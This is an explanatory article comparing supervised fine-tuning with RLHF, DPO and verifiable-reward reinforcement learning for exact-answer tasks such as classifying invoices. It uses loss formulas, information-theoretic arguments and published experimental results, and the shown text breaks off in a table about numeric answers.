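# When supervised fine-tuning can replace RLHF: exact-answer tasks and preference tasks

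## What do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both adapt a language model to the tasks people want it to do. SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers, while RLHF trains it to produce answers that people prefer to the alternatives.

According to a common argument, SFT is enough for a task with one right answer, because a developer can collect right answers and train the model to imitate them. On this view, human preferences are needed only when no single answer is right. For an assistant in a company's accounts department, "How many invoices are overdue?" has one correct answer, which anyone with the ledger can write down. "Write a reply to this customer" has many acceptable answers, some better than others, and the ledger doesn't show which is best.

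The argument has many versions, and none is canonical. In his textbook The RLHF Book, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a claim close to the argument's second half, that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. Whether the whole argument holds depends on what each method trains a model to do.

### Imitating a target

Both methods start from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained further. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly picking one of these tokens and adding it to the sequence.

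A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In an example from the RLHF Book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, scraps of news and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. A model that predicts text well also reproduces people's mistakes about as often as people make them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

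SFT continues the training on a chosen dataset. Each record holds a prompt x and a labelled target y, the answer for the model to reproduce. (A target that is a full written response usually goes by the name of demonstration.) If the target has n tokens, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

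where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the target's second token, once it has the prompt and the first token. The sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole target. Pretraining uses the same loss, with one difference that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the book, explains: in SFT usually only the tokens of the response count, so the model learns how to answer and not how to ask.

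In the invoice question, the target is the single token "7". If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero.

The loss is calculated the same way for the customer reply, but it is less clear how useful a low loss is. If the demonstration opens with "Dear Ms Ortiz", the update raises the probability of "Dear" after this prompt. Because probabilities sum to 1, the probability of other openings such as "Hello" falls, even though "Hello" would have worked just as well. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes that a target can show the right tone, format and level of detail without showing what distinguishes it from another acceptable answer. Over many demonstrations, SFT moves the model towards the mix of replies in the dataset, including the dull ones.

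### Learning from comparisons

The RLHF recipe that became standard was used to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to supply the human input. In the first step, SFT, the contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting training set, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

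Contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair records which response the contractor judged better. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single score, r.

To get from "A is better than B" to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

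P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a judge prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 95% if it leads by three. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use. It does allow for disagreement between judges, which is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

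The reward model's loss on a pair of responses is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This is again the negative log-probability of a label, in this case the response people preferred. So training the reward model, the part of RLHF that learns directly from human judgements, is ordinary supervised learning.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either response is good. Suppose the model gives two wrong counts of overdue invoices, 5 and 9, and a labeller picks 5 because it is closer to the correct number or because it is worded more politely. The dataset records that 5 was preferred, but not that both answers are wrong.

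Reinforcement learning enters only at the last step, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Then the model writes new responses and the cycle repeats. Researchers call such training on-policy, because the responses come from the model in its current state and not from a fixed dataset. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in some pretraining, the quantity to maximise is

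average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ SFT model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the SFT model, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over responses the trained model writes. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the SFT model would seldom have written. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

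This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

p*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal RLHF model is the SFT model with its responses reweighted by reward. If one response scores one point higher than another, its relative odds are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero probability whatever its score, which is one reason to do SFT first. Sebastian Raschka adds a practical reason, which is that an SFT model writes responses plausible enough for comparisons between them to be informative.

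### Dropping one half of RLHF

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the formula above around. If the best model is the SFT model reweighted by reward, then a response's reward is recoverable from how much more probable that response has become. The recovered reward includes the term Z(x), which is very expensive to compute. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference, so it cancels. For a pair in which A beat B, this leaves

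loss = −log sigmoid(β log [p(A | x) / p_SFT(A | x)] − β log [p(B | x) / p_SFT(B | x)])

Like SFT, DPO trains on a fixed dataset with a classification-style loss, and the model doesn't need to generate text during training. But each DPO record contains a response to move away from as well as one to move towards. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

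Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning from RLHF but discards the preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. A response earned 10 points if it was correct and 0 otherwise. For school maths problems, the checker extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the answer key. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could verify.

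These methods draw on three kinds of signal, which ask different things of people.

| Signal | What a person must supply | What it conveys | Methods that use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The answer itself: "7", or a complete reply to the customer | An answer to reproduce | SFT |
| Checker's verdict | A test of correctness, such as an answer key or a program; the model writes the responses | Right or wrong | RLVR |
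| Comparison | A choice between two responses to the same prompt | Which is better, but not whether either is good | RLHF, DPO |

For the invoice question, the target and the answer key are the same, so a developer can label the data before choosing a training method. The same spreadsheet of questions and correct numbers works for SFT, which trains the model to imitate the text "7", and for RLVR, which checks the model's answer against 7.

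### Two questions that are easy to confuse

RLHF uses human preferences as its training signal and reinforcement learning to train on that signal, but the two can be separated. Preferences can also reach a model through SFT. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA made chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, by sampling several responses to each prompt from another company's model and using a reward model to select the best one as the SFT target. The SFT loss is still plain imitation, but the responses being imitated were selected using a model of what people prefer.

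*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that treats SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The SFT update matches the one reinforcement learning would make if the model earned a reward only for copying the target word for word, and the reward was larger the less likely the model was to produce that copy. This reward makes sense when the target is an exact answer such as "7", but it is strange for a letter to a customer, which can be written well in many ways.

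Saying that SFT is enough for exact-answer tasks implies both that they don't need human preferences and that they don't need reinforcement learning. The first claim could be true and the second false, as the results of Lambert and colleagues hint. Their 8-billion-parameter model had already gone through SFT and DPO when RLVR raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers, from 84.3% to 87.6%. In a separate experiment on the same problems, adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict worked less well than using the verdict alone. This is fairly weak evidence about SFT because they compared the RLVR model with the model before RLVR, not with one given more SFT, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score stayed at 93.5%.

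### What developers do now

Developers of large general-purpose models mostly use these methods in sequence rather than choosing between them. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from the InstructGPT pipeline of 2022–23, to open recipes in 2024 that ran SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, to 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central to post-training. R1 itself went through two rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

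*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a recent pipeline. NVIDIA ran SFT on more than 7 million examples, then RLVR across 21 training environments including maths, code and safety, then separate reinforcement learning on software engineering. A final RLHF stage, aimed at instruction-following and the general quality of interaction, used a reward model trained on human preference data. The RLVR stage also used this reward model, so its rewards were not all verifiable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a simpler pipeline for Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model. It consisted of SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty.

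Post-training recipes are still changing. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added a stage after SFT and RLVR in which more than ten specialist models gave token-by-token feedback on the main model's own responses.

A team adapting a model to one job, such as answering questions about invoices, has more choice about whether to add preference training. Lambert notes that many specialised models use SFT alone, and recommends that all such work start by testing how far SFT can go. Sebastian Raschka would add preference training only to fix a measured failure that comparisons between responses capture well, because every extra stage costs money and can make the model worse at something it already does well.

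## Why would labels be enough when a task has one right answer?

In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) call SFT the "de facto standard" for tasks with "a clear cut answer", such as classification. Their reason is that RLHF needs a dataset of human preferences and a reward model, which is a lot to build for a task that a small team can label directly. Their own task is sorting scanned documents into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and memo.

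A more principled argument for using labels alone is that preference data would add nothing when a task has one right answer, even if collecting it cost nothing. This argument depends on what counts as an exact answer.

### What makes an answer exact

An answer is exact if the input determines it, the labeller knows it, and a stated rule determines which outputs count as the same answer. For example, "How many invoices are overdue?" has an exact answer when the ledger is provided. "How many of these invoices will customers pay by Friday?" also has one right answer, but a labeller working on Monday can't know it yet.

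Checking an output against a label requires a rule for when the two match, because one answer can take several written forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) uses a "task-dependent equivalence relation", which counts an output as correct if it matches the label in meaning. The relation depends on the task because 1/2 and 0.5 are interchangeable in most arithmetic, but not in an exercise on turning fractions into decimals.

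The SFT loss does not treat equivalent answers as equally correct. If the target is "0.5", training lowers the probability of "1/2" along with that of every wrong answer. This is usually harmless, since a model that always writes "0.5" is always right, and a program can read its output more easily. Labels in mixed formats are riskier. A model might give 30% of its probability to "0.5", 30% to "1/2" and 40% to "0.2". The right value then has 60% of the probability, but the most likely single output is wrong. Writing every label in one format avoids this problem.

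### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Each input has one correct answer, up to the rule of equivalence.
2. A label gives that answer.
3. SFT on enough labels produces a model that gives the correct answer to new inputs.
4. Comparisons between answers add no information about the correct answer that the label lacks.

Therefore SFT is enough, and human preferences are unnecessary.

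If a label already contains everything that a comparison could reveal about the correct answer, no training method needs the comparison. This conclusion requires no assumption about SFT. The conclusion that SFT is enough also depends on the third premise, which is an empirical claim about training. If that premise is false, the developer needs another way to train on the same labels, such as RLVR, but still doesn't need preferences.

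| Premise | Where it holds | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer | A fixed category, or an exact count | A list whose order is free, or a number where a near miss deserves some credit |
| A label gives it | The labeller knows the answer and records it correctly | Labels are wrong, or nobody can supply them |
| SFT recovers it | Short answers, on inputs like those in training | Answers that take several steps to work out, or that depend on facts the model doesn't have |
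| Comparisons add nothing | Every input has a label, and all errors count equally | People can judge an answer but not write one, or some errors are worse than others |

### How much information a label carries

A label can carry more information than a comparison between two responses. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that picks one of K options carries up to log₂ K bits, so a label for one of 16 document categories carries up to 4 bits. A comparison carries at most 1 bit because it has only two possible outcomes.

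The label also implies every comparison between the right answer and a wrong one. If there are 16 categories and the label is "invoice", a program can write out all 15 pairs in which "invoice" beats another category, with no further human labeling. A person who could only compare categories would need at least 15 comparisons to establish the right one, because each wrong category has to lose at least once.

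A label identifies the right answer but doesn't rank the wrong ones. A comparison could record that filing an invoice under "form" does less damage than filing it under "advertisement". The premise that labels are enough therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to treat all errors alike. If a developer scores answers only as right or wrong, ranking the wrong ones doesn't affect the score.

A reward model does not help either. If a developer trains one on all 15 pairs for every document and it learns them perfectly, it scores the correct category above the others, which a checker with the answer key does without any training. If it learns them imperfectly, it sometimes scores a wrong category highest, and RLHF trains the language model towards that mistake.

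log₂ K is an upper limit, because a label carries little new information if the model already expected it. In a post about learning efficiency, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel measures the information in a one-token label as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. At p = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. A right-or-wrong verdict on one sampled answer carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 0.08 at the same p. The verdict adds so little because the model's answer was almost certain to be wrong.

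A program can compute the verdict from the label and the model's answer, so on average the verdict can't contain more information than the label. Patel notes that under these formulas the verdict contains more once p passes 0.5, but this compares one particular label with an average over possible verdicts. The blogger bledden, in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested the general idea on a toy problem, memorising one value out of N. The theory predicts that supervised learning needs the same number of attempts whatever N is, while learning from a right-or-wrong signal needs more as N grows. The prediction held in 60 training runs.

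More bits are not always better. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens in the target, while reinforcement learning gets a roughly constant amount from each response. In one of the company's experiments, reinforcement learning on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 responses each could supply only 320,000 bits, at one bit per response. Supervised fine-tuning on full written solutions supplies far more, but much of that information concerns wording and layout.

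Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, suggest that the extra detail in a written solution can hinder SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K maths problems while adjusting only 13 parameters, which leaves very little room to store anything. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. They hypothesise that SFT has to fit every detail of the solution, relevant or not, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. This matters less as the target gets shorter, because a one-word label such as "invoice" contains almost nothing except the answer.

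### Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction

If the developer uses the labels for RLVR instead, the reward is 1 when the model's output equals the label y and 0 otherwise. The expected reward J is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward. Every output except y earns nothing, so only one term survives:

J = P(y)

The expected reward is simply the probability of the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that increases a quantity fastest. By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y). Rearranged, this gives

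∇J = ∇P(y) = P(y) × ∇ log P(y)

SFT minimises −log P(y), so it follows ∇ log P(y). On any one prompt, the two methods therefore push the parameters in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning gradient is P(y) times the SFT gradient. The reward that Jiang and colleagues use to write SFT as reinforcement learning is larger for less likely targets and exactly cancels this factor. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) use the same step to show that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

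Suppose the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.01. The expected gradient from reinforcement learning is then 100 times smaller than the gradient from SFT. If the model samples eight answers to the prompt, the chance that at least one is correct is about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸). Otherwise, all eight rewards are zero and the basic algorithm makes no update. SFT makes an update every time because the label supplies the correct answer, which the model would rarely sample.

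The two methods weight prompts differently because P(y), the probability the model gives the correct answer, varies from prompt to prompt. If it were the same for every prompt, a higher learning rate could make up for the smaller average push from maximizing expected reward. For a one-token answer, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives the push on the correct token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This push is 1 − P(y) for the SFT loss and P(y) × (1 − P(y)) for expected accuracy, which here equals expected reward.

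| P(y) before the update | Push from SFT | Expected push from 0/1 reward | Chance that eight samples include y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | over 99.9% |

SFT updates the model about ten times more strongly on a prompt it has a 0.01 probability of answering correctly than on one where that probability is 0.9. With reinforcement learning, the update is about nine times weaker on the harder prompt. Most of its training effect therefore comes from prompts the model can already answer fairly often, and very little comes from those it nearly always gets wrong.

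Tajwar and colleagues express the same difference as a series:

log P = −[(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − P)ᵏ is the chance that k samples in a row all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term. The logarithm also includes the later terms, which matter most when success is rare. They consider the logarithm the principled objective for any task with a right answer, and argue that people use reinforcement learning only as "a workaround to this non-differentiability". When a model samples a chain of reasoning before it answers, calculating P(y) would mean summing over every chain it might have written, so the developer can't follow the gradient directly. When the model answers straight away, calculating P(y) takes one pass through the model, so the developer doesn't need the workaround.

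The MaxRL paper also reports a direct test on an exact-answer task, in which an image classifier was trained on ImageNet in three ways. With the standard supervised loss, accuracy climbed steadily. With a 0/1 reward and REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, accuracy made no meaningful progress from its low starting point, even with a very large number of samples per image. MaxRL, which averages the update over only the correct samples instead of all of them, came close to the supervised result once it had enough samples. This is good evidence that labels are enough, but the setting favours that conclusion. The factor P(y) slows learning most when a classifier starts out nearly always wrong, and a pretrained language model often starts with much higher accuracy.

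Experiments on language models show how much the starting point matters. Li and colleagues compared the usual loss, −log P, with −P, applying each to every token of the target. Neither loss requires sampling, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting from sampling chance. One task used figfont puzzles, which ask for a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The models had seen so few of these that they initially gave the target tokens an average probability of about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles exactly after training with −log P and none after training with −P.

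The order reversed on maths, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% across five benchmarks after training with −P and 22.7% after training with −log P. The targets were long worked solutions, and the model already gave their tokens an average probability of 0.81 before training. Li and colleagues conclude that for a strong model the improbable tokens in such a solution are mostly noise, which −log P emphasises and −P plays down. So SFT's heavy emphasis on improbable targets helps when the model knows little and the targets are clean, and a one-word label from a careful labeller is about as clean as a target can be.

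Newer reinforcement learning algorithms narrow the gap by making their updates closer to SFT's. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for reasoning models, divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of samples. With enough samples, this raises the update at P(y) = 0.01 to about a tenth of SFT's. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that MaxRL's average update is a likelihood update multiplied by the chance that at least one sample is correct. If only one output is correct, that likelihood update is the SFT update, so eight samples at P(y) = 0.01 give an average of 7.7% of the SFT update. This share approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

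Davis and Recht describe a way to reproduce SFT by sampling, though they concede that it isn't very practical. The model generates answers until the labelled one turns up, discards the others, and trains on that one. They also show that, for a flexible enough model, maximizing either P, the probability of a correct answer, or log P puts all the probability on correct answers. No version of the algorithm makes progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, but in an exact-answer task the engineer can supply the label.

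### When the labels disagree

The two methods do reach different destinations if the labels conflict. Suppose a dataset contains 100 near-identical billing documents, of which labellers marked 70 "invoice" and 30 "form". If q is the probability that the model gives to "invoice", the average SFT loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the model pays heavily for the 30 documents whose labels it considers almost impossible. As Song and colleagues note, the SFT loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant. The divergence here averages over the labels and not, as the RLHF penalty does, over the model's own responses, and it reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. SFT learns 70/30. (With enough capacity and enough passes over the data, a model can instead memorise the label of each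 document, but that doesn't help with a new one.)

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, where the first earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and the reward is otherwise 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning moves the model towards a 100/0 split. A KL penalty stops it a little short. With β = 0.1 and an even starting split, the optimum is about 98/2.

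If the SFT model always gives its most likely answer, which practitioners call greedy decoding, it outputs "invoice" every time and matches a fresh label with probability 0.70, the same as the model trained on rewards. Reinforcement learning does better here only if the SFT model samples its answers, which lowers its probability of a match to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with either of two rewards. One was the usual 0/1 reward, and the other was the log-probability of the correct answer, which resembles the SFT loss but still lets the model reason first. With sampled answers, the log-probability model scored 34.7% and the 0/1 model 41.4%. With greedy decoding, they scored 43.3% and 42.7%. Nearly all of the 0/1 reward's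 apparent advantage therefore came from the decoding method.

Whether the model should give "invoice" a probability of 70% or nearly 100% depends on why the labels disagree. If the 30 "form" labels are mistakes, every document is an invoice, and greedy decoding gets all 100 right even though it matches only 70 of the labels. If the documents are genuinely borderline, the 70% is useful because the accounts department could send anything below 90% to a person. A model trained on 0/1 rewards is poor at flagging such documents because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, its reward barely distinguishes between being wrong with 99% confidence and being wrong with 100%. If most of the labels are wrong, say 70 out of 100, SFT with greedy decoding and reinforcement learning both settle on the wrong answer.

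### What the argument needs

This argument holds only when the output is short. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Jiang and colleagues describe how this mismatch lets errors compound. Even without compounding, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time gets all of a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time. Errors have little chance to accumulate in a category or a count, which is only a few tokens long.

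Supervised fine-tuning requires correct labels, or at least labels whose errors vary enough that the right answer is still the most common one. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, because a checker with a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers.

New inputs must also resemble the training inputs. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and accuracy under this rule kept rising throughout SFT. But when the model was tested with the face cards counting as 11, 12 and 13, accuracy peaked early at 17.5% and fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT.

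Jungo and Fischer found a milder version of this pattern in document classification. On test images from the same archive as the training images, SFT scored 85.6% and reinforcement learning 77.5%. On more modern documents from other sources, SFT scored 94.2% and reinforcement learning 96.2%. The difference on the modern documents is small, and the researchers suspect that unstable training lowered the reinforcement-learning model's score on the archive images. Still, the result fits the argument's premise, which covers only new inputs of the same sort as the training data.

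Finally, the model must be able to infer the answer from the input in the little computation it does before the first token. A small model can't do this for competition maths. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment, SFT on bare answers left a Llama model at 14.4% on MATH, slightly below the 17.1% it scored before training. A model can answer the overdue-invoice question if the prompt includes a ledger short enough to count without writing out steps. If the prompt leaves the ledger out, "7" is still the correct label, but training on it can only teach the model to answer such questions with a plausible number.

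## Does the argument hold for categories, numbers and lists?

The answer to many exact-answer tasks is a category, a number or a list. In an accounts department, a model might sort incoming documents by type, estimate how many days a customer will take to pay, or name every customer with an overdue invoice. In each case someone can record the right answer without comparing two responses. But the SFT loss treats every target as a string of tokens. This suits categories, which are only names, but it doesn't account for some wrong numbers being closer than others, or for lists often being correct in more than one order.

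### Categories

When the test data resemble the training data, SFT on labels is hard to beat. In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They trained three models of 3 or 4 billion parameters on four public datasets. The SFT models learned to write the category without reasoning first. The GRPO models reasoned before answering, and a rule gave them one point for the right category and one for the right format. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three models.

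| Dataset | Before training | GRPO | SFT | Hybrid (GTA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews, 5 grades of sentiment | 32.0% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Voice-assistant requests, 18 types | 47.8% | 88.5% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Tweets, 6 emotions | 50.5% | 80.5% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| BBC news articles, 5 topics | 65.4% | 93.9% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

SFT beat GRPO in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, by between 1.1 and 18.6 points. On the movie reviews, the researchers extended GRPO training to 10,000 steps, about ten passes through the data, and it still did worse than the hybrid.

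GRPO has a particular weakness on tasks like these, which follows from its formula. Each sampled answer gets an advantage, and the size of the update depends on it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A model that picks the right category 95% of the time will get all eight answers right on 66% of prompts, and it learns nothing from those prompts. SFT still updates the model when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

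Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, measured how often this happens. One of their tasks was to predict from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper. Before reinforcement learning began, their 4-billion-parameter model got all eight samples right on 69.5% of the training examples and all eight wrong on 8.6%. Only the remaining 21.9% could contribute to an update. To fix this, they drew extra examples, discarded those where the samples agreed, and kept the categories balanced. With the discarding step, training reached its peak three to five times faster. Without the balancing, a model predicting hospital readmissions predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, when the true rate was 22%.

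The same work also tests plain labels on difficult text. In the full method, a large model writes a rulebook, and the small model is trained on reasoning based on those rules and then with the improved GRPO. The baseline was the same small model trained on labels alone, with a classification head (an extra output layer that gives one score per category). The researchers reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A category's F1 combines precision (the share of the items the model put there that belong there) with recall (the share of the items belonging there that the model found).

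| Task | Labels only | Training on a larger model's reasoning | Full method with GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal contracts, 3 categories | 0.847 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| Paper acceptance, 2 categories | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| Hospital readmission, 2 categories | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.652 |

Zhou and colleagues chose these inputs, which averaged more than 2,000 tokens, because the labels seemed to require reasoning. Even so, training on labels alone came within half a point of the full method on two of the three tasks. The full method mostly adds a readable explanation for each decision, which may well be worth having in a hospital.

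Zeng and colleagues' hybrid, called guess-think-answer, uses the labels twice. The model writes a quick guess, then some reasoning, then a final answer. The SFT loss applies only to the guess, and GRPO trains the rest. If the two updates conflict, the method keeps only the one from GRPO. The hybrid beat SFT in all 12 pairings, which is unlikely to be luck, but the average gain was 0.6 points and the smallest was one BBC article out of 1,000. An ablation shows that the gain over GRPO came from the supervised loss rather than the extra step in the format. When Zeng and colleagues trained the guess with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, Qwen2.5's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 61.6% to 57.4%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

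Starting with SFT matters even more when the model knows little about the task. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to sort Arabic memes into four categories. About two-thirds of the test set was "not propaganda". GRPO without any SFT reached a macro-F1 of 0.33, and the best SFT model reached 0.54. GRPO applied after SFT reached 0.60 with an added reward that discouraged very short reasoning.

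On accuracy, however, GRPO alone scored 70.9%, slightly above the best SFT model's 70.3%. The reward counted every meme equally, so a model could earn most of it while doing poorly on the rare categories. The SFT data also included written explanations as well as labels and, in the best version, reasoning from GPT-4.1. A related model with a classification head was trained on labels alone. It reached 76.6% accuracy, four points above the SFT-then-GRPO model, and a macro-F1 of 0.594, nearly the same as that model's. On English hateful memes, SFT followed by GRPO scored 0.80, higher than the classification head's 0.77.

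All of these comparisons tested models on data from the same source as the training data. Jungo and Fischer, whose document classifier did slightly better with reinforcement learning on modern documents, also tested categories missing from the training data. They trained models on ten of the 16 document types, then asked them to choose among the other six. On the ten familiar types, the methods scored about the same, with 89.3% for SFT and 90.2% for reinforcement learning. On the six new types, SFT scored 43.2% and reinforcement learning 78.7%.

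A further test suggests why. The researchers showed the models documents of the ten familiar types but listed only the six new types as options, so no permitted answer was right. Against the instructions, the SFT model named the true type 76.8% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the reinforcement learning model. SFT had taught the model the ten names, but apparently also to ignore the list in the prompt. However, SFT did better when models trained on document images had to classify the extracted text instead. It scored 60.6% and reinforcement learning 52.5%, though unstable training may have held back the latter.

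None of these experiments needed humans to compare answers, because a program could compute every reward from the labels. Plain SFT was the best or nearly the best use of those labels when the set of categories was fixed and the inputs were familiar. If the list of categories changes from one prompt to the next, developers have good reason to try reinforcement learning on the same labels, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one study of one model.

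### Numbers

Suppose the target is 100 and the model writes numbers digit by digit. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* that 101 and 200 each differ from the target by one token, even though one is off by 1 and the other by 100. The SFT loss (cross-entropy) ignores this difference. If a model is certain of every digit except the first, where it gives 90% to "1" and 10% to "2", its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105, and its average error is 10. If it is instead unsure only of the last digit, where it gives 10% to "1", the loss is the same but the average error is 0.1.

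Cross-entropy still teaches the model the correct number when there is enough data and the input determines that number, because both models reach zero loss only by putting all their probability on 100. When the model is uncertain, someone has to decide which single number to report, and the choice depends on how errors are measured.

Say a model estimates that a customer will pay in 3 days with probability 0.4, in 9 days with probability 0.3, and in 10 days with probability 0.3. The most likely value (the mode) is 3. The median is 9, where the cumulative probability first passes one half. The mean is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.9.

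| Reported number | Chance of being wrong | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
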